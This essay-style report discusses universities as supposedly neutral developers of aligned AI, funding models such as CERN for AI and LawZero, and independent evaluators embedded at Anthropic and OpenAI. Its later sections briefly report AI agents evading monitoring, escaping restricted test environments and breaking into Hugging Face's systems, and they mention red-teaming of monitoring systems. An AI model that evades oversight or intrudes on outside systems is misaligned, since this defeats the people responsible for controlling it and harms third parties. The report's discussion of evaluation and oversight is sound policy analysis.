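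Outsiders can replicate a result without trusting the funder or the researchers, but they need access to the materials behind it. ETH Zurich could check K2-Think's scores because the model's training data was public, but outsiders still cannot repeat DeepSeek-R1-Safe's safety training.

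## The arguments over universities as neutral developers

People who want universities to build aligned models often call universities neutral. Some mean that a university has no product to sell. Others mean that it takes no side on contested values, or that competing companies trust it. An institution can easily have one of these qualities without the others.

The universities behind Apertus don't sell it, but its charter states a political preference for gradual change over radical change. Arena sells services to AI companies, yet competing companies send it their unreleased models, perhaps mainly because a high ranking is valuable to them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and doesn't sell any, has a better claim to the trust of the companies whose models it tests. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report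 (February to March 2026)*. But METR describes its purpose as informing the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and someone who thinks those risks are exaggerated may not consider it neutral.

### The case for universities

A university exists to teach and to add to knowledge, so it can release a model that earns nothing, or publish results that make its own model look bad. MBZUAI, for example, listed 14 measures on which a Chinese model beat its own K2 Horizon. A company can publish such results too, but it may lose customers.

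Academics also get credit for explaining how they did something, which gives them a reason to publish their methods and data. They also get credit for finding mistakes in each other's work. ETH Zurich's critique of K2-Think depended on both practices, and its researchers didn't need permission from anyone in Abu Dhabi to publish it.

Tenure protects some of these critics. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that they later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise to admit outside evaluators. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. A university would find it much harder to dismiss a tenured professor, but the students and postdocs who do much of the work have no such protection.

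Development by a university doesn't guarantee these advantages. Zhejiang University released DeepSeek-R1-Safe without the training data or training script, while Ai2, which isn't a university, published both for Olmo. The arguments therefore support open development by people who can withstand criticism, whether they work at universities or elsewhere.

### The Kalven Report

The classic statement of institutional neutrality comes from the University of Chicago. In 1967, with American campuses divided over the Vietnam War, its president asked seven professors, led by the law professor Harry Kalven, to define the university's role in political and social action. The Kalven committee reasoned that a university needs the widest possible disagreement to do its work, and that it cannot adopt a collective opinion without pressuring members who disagree. It concluded that professors and students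 should speak for themselves, and that the university should be "the home and sponsor of critics" rather than a critic itself.

The committee allowed two exceptions. A university should defend itself when society threatens its mission or free inquiry. It also acts as an institution when it owns property, accepts money or awards honours, and in rare cases it may need to consider whether those actions conflict with important social values. One member, the economist George Stigler, objected to the second exception because he didn't want the university to use its property or money to promote any moral or political cause.

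This scheme is hard to apply to a chatbot. If a lab releases a model as its own work, as the Alpaca team did, the university can still be home to people who think the model's values are wrong. But Apertus carries the names of two universities, and the president of MBZUAI is a corresponding author of the K2 papers. These models come closer to expressing a university's collective opinion, and a professor who disagrees with their answers probably can't afford to train another one. Accepting Huawei's chips or NVIDIA's money falls under the committee's second exception, so a university cannot treat such a partnership as purely the researchers' business.

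Brian Soucek, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, calls neutrality a myth in *The Opinionated University*. He argues that universities express values through their policies as well as their statements, so staying silent does not make them neutral. His objection is even harder to avoid with a language model. A university president can decline to comment on a war, but a chatbot's developers have to train it to respond in some way when a user asks about one, and both refusing and giving a balanced list of opinions are choices. The committee's advice is still useful because developers can avoid adding opinions that the model doesn't need.

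### Values and states

If somebody has to choose a model's values, a university's choice may be no more legitimate than a company's. The usual reply is that a university can publish its choice and let others change it. Singapore's SEA-LION project could adapt Apertus for its region because the weights were available. If several universities released models with different charters, users would have a real choice. But most people keep the default settings, and few can retrain a model.

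The disagreement also affects only some of a model's behavior. The Apertus team treated 16% of its preference-training prompts as controversial. Nearly everyone wants a model to translate accurately and to refuse to help build a bomb, so a developer can be close to neutral on most requests even if it is clearly partisan on the rest.

States have interests too. China's rules on model output apply to services built on university models, and the chair of MBZUAI's trustees sits on Abu Dhabi's AI council. Democracies also put pressure on universities. In April 2025 the US government froze more than $2 billion in research grants to Harvard after the university rejected its demands on hiring, admissions and other matters. A federal judge ruled the freeze unlawful that September. Harvard is private and extremely rich, and a poorer university might have given in before the case reached a judge.

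Supporters of public funding reply that a research agency with no policy of its own to defend is less likely to interfere than a ministry. A university could also take money from several countries, or from both public bodies and charities, so that no single funder could stop the project. This would reduce the risk of interference, but the university would still be subject to the laws of the country it is in.

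### Money, small models and missing safeguards

Universities cannot pay for the largest models, and they struggle to maintain smaller ones. Even with a public supercomputer, the Apertus team produced a model that scored below Olmo 2 on most English tests, and the leaders of Ai2's Olmo team later left for Microsoft. One answer is that a university model can be useful without being the strongest available, for example for confidential translations in Ticino.

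If universities build only modest models, however, they will have little direct influence over the assistants most people use or the systems that could do the most damage. Limiting themselves to such models also does little to solve the problem of maintenance, since few labs have permanent technical staff, as CSCS and Ai2 do.

Findings from small models may not apply to large ones either, though the evidence is mixed. The 7-billion-parameter RealSafe-R1 refused harmless requests much more often than the 32-billion-parameter version, but all six sizes of K2 Horizon had the same main weaknesses. Researchers can therefore use small models to find problems worth checking, but a developer still has to repeat the tests at full size.

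Some risks cannot be recreated at small scale. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points to AI agents that evaded monitoring and escaped from restricted test environments inside large companies. Such incidents depend on the company's monitoring, permissions and staff as well as the model, and a university lab with four chips cannot reproduce those conditions.

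The last technical objection is that a university may give the public a false sense of security by releasing a model whose safety training users can remove. The objection applies equally to companies that publish weights, and the training still helps users who leave it in place. A university could instead host its strongest model itself, but it would need staff to run the service, and outsiders could not check the model as thoroughly.

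### Other ways to organise the work

Some of these difficulties disappear if universities supply methods, data and tests and leave finished models to others. This arrangement has the best record so far. Stanford researchers published direct preference optimization in 2023, and the Tülu team later used it for a stage of its recipe. Meta changed Llama 2's system prompt partly because of *XSTest*. The researchers did not have to host a model or choose a complete set of values for it, although every safety test involves some judgement about what a model should refuse.

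The weakness is that companies decide what to adopt, so a company can use a university's training method to improve its product and ignore the university's warning about that product. Academics would also depend on companies for models to study, and without the original training data they could not easily investigate how a problem began.

A shared public laboratory would give researchers models of their own. The proposal is usually called "CERN for AI", after the particle physics centre that 12 European countries founded near Geneva in 1954. CERN's members pay roughly according to national income, its founding convention rules out military work, and it must make its results public. No single university could afford CERN's machines. Supporters want the same arrangement for large AI models, with several countries sharing the cost and no single country in control.

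The comparison with CERN has limits. Physicists have little reason to keep their collision data from each other because nobody sells it, whereas a strong AI model has commercial and military value. Members of a similar organization for AI would have to agree on what the model should refuse as well as how to pay for it. CERN also works slowly by the standards of AI. It approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and started it in 2008, but AI chips become outdated in a few years.

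Europe has funded parts of the idea. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion for very large AI computing centres, a partnership it compared to a CERN for AI. That November it started RAISE, a pilot with just over €100 million to pool computing power, data and researchers for science. Neither plan created a single laboratory to build a safe model. The computing centres also involve private companies, so they might not be free of commercial interests.

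Advocates of public AI care more about the service that people use. They want a model that anyone can use, run by an operator that answers to the public, much like a public library or broadcaster. Apertus and the free hosted version from Public AI are the nearest working example. Current AI, a partnership for public-interest AI, launched at the Paris summit in February 2025 with $400 million in commitments and hoped to reach $2.5 billion over five years. Its backers included governments and charities, but also Google and Salesforce.

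Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of modern deep learning, chose to launch an independent nonprofit, LawZero, rather than a university lab. It started in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. If LawZero spent all of that on training and none on salaries, it could pay for two and a half runs the size of Apertus's at the prices used for the other models.

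LawZero set out to develop what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It could guard other AI systems by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. With a limit of 1%, it would allow an action with an estimated risk of 0.9%, and if an agent took 10,000 such actions, about 90 would cause harm. Someone therefore has to decide where to set the limit and what counts as harm, so this design does not avoid the choice of values.

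LawZero has no commercial product to protect, and its staff don't have to teach or apply for a grant every few years. But some of its donors have ties to the AI industry. They include Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife. LawZero also started from the view that AI agents are dangerous, so rival companies may not accept it as a referee.

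### Assessors who do not compete with developers

A developer should not be the only one to evaluate its model, and universities have not solved this problem. The teams behind Apertus, K2 Horizon and DeepSeek-R1-Safe all ran their own safety tests. Outsiders are free to repeat the tests, but they need expertise and, for the largest models, a lot of chips. A university that criticises another developer's model can also be a competitor, as ETH Zurich was when one of its labs criticised K2-Think.

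Companies have begun to let in assessors who don't sell rival models. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

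Outside review can also change what a company publishes. METR (2026) found in May that part of Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated research. METR then updated its review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, both promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had started work. OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary a good deal:

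| Assessor | Staff and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Roughly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information |
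| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

Anthropic cannot block a METR report, but it can remove some information. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, confidential legal advice and model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work, and METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR gets its money from individuals, charities and public bodies, but it accepts free model access and usage credits from companies and could not do much of its work without them.

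OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for further access. Transluce takes no payment, keeps editorial control and can report which requests OpenAI refused, but it says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the agreement.

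Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but concludes that they do not fulfil Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

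Other critics focused on the assessors' limited access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of them could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Even Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

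Another dispute is over when assessors should publish the problems they find. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly allow this, because an early announcement can help attackers. But if the wait is long, the public may learn of a fault only after it no longer matters to the company's decisions.

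When Transluce disagrees with OpenAI, it can appeal to the company's safety and security committee, which Zico Kolter still chaired in September. The committee will also receive Transluce's full findings. It may handle a complaint well, but it is part of OpenAI.

Anthropic's broader access has not guaranteed a fuller public account. In its report on the early 2026 exercise with four companies, METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by contrast, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

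The later assessment covered how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a more commercially sensitive subject, so the two reports don't prove that Anthropic has become more secretive. They do show a problem for an evaluator that rival companies trust. Companies let METR in because it keeps their secrets, but the more it has to withhold, the more the public has to take its word. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

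Critics of Anthropic's arrangement compare it with financial auditing, where conflicts of interest are a familiar problem, and want stronger government regulation. Charnock and colleagues suggest protections that companies could adopt now. Assessors would publish detailed reports at least every three months, companies would give reasons for refusing access, and serious disputes would go to the board. They also want assessors to take the worst unresolved problems to a government body as the practice matures. The agreements of October and November meet some of these standards, but either company could decline to renew them.

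A university that publishes its weights, data and code avoids most of this bargaining. Anyone can test Apertus without EPFL's permission, and EPFL cannot edit the findings. But assessors still have to choose to test it, and they have concentrated on the companies with the most powerful models.
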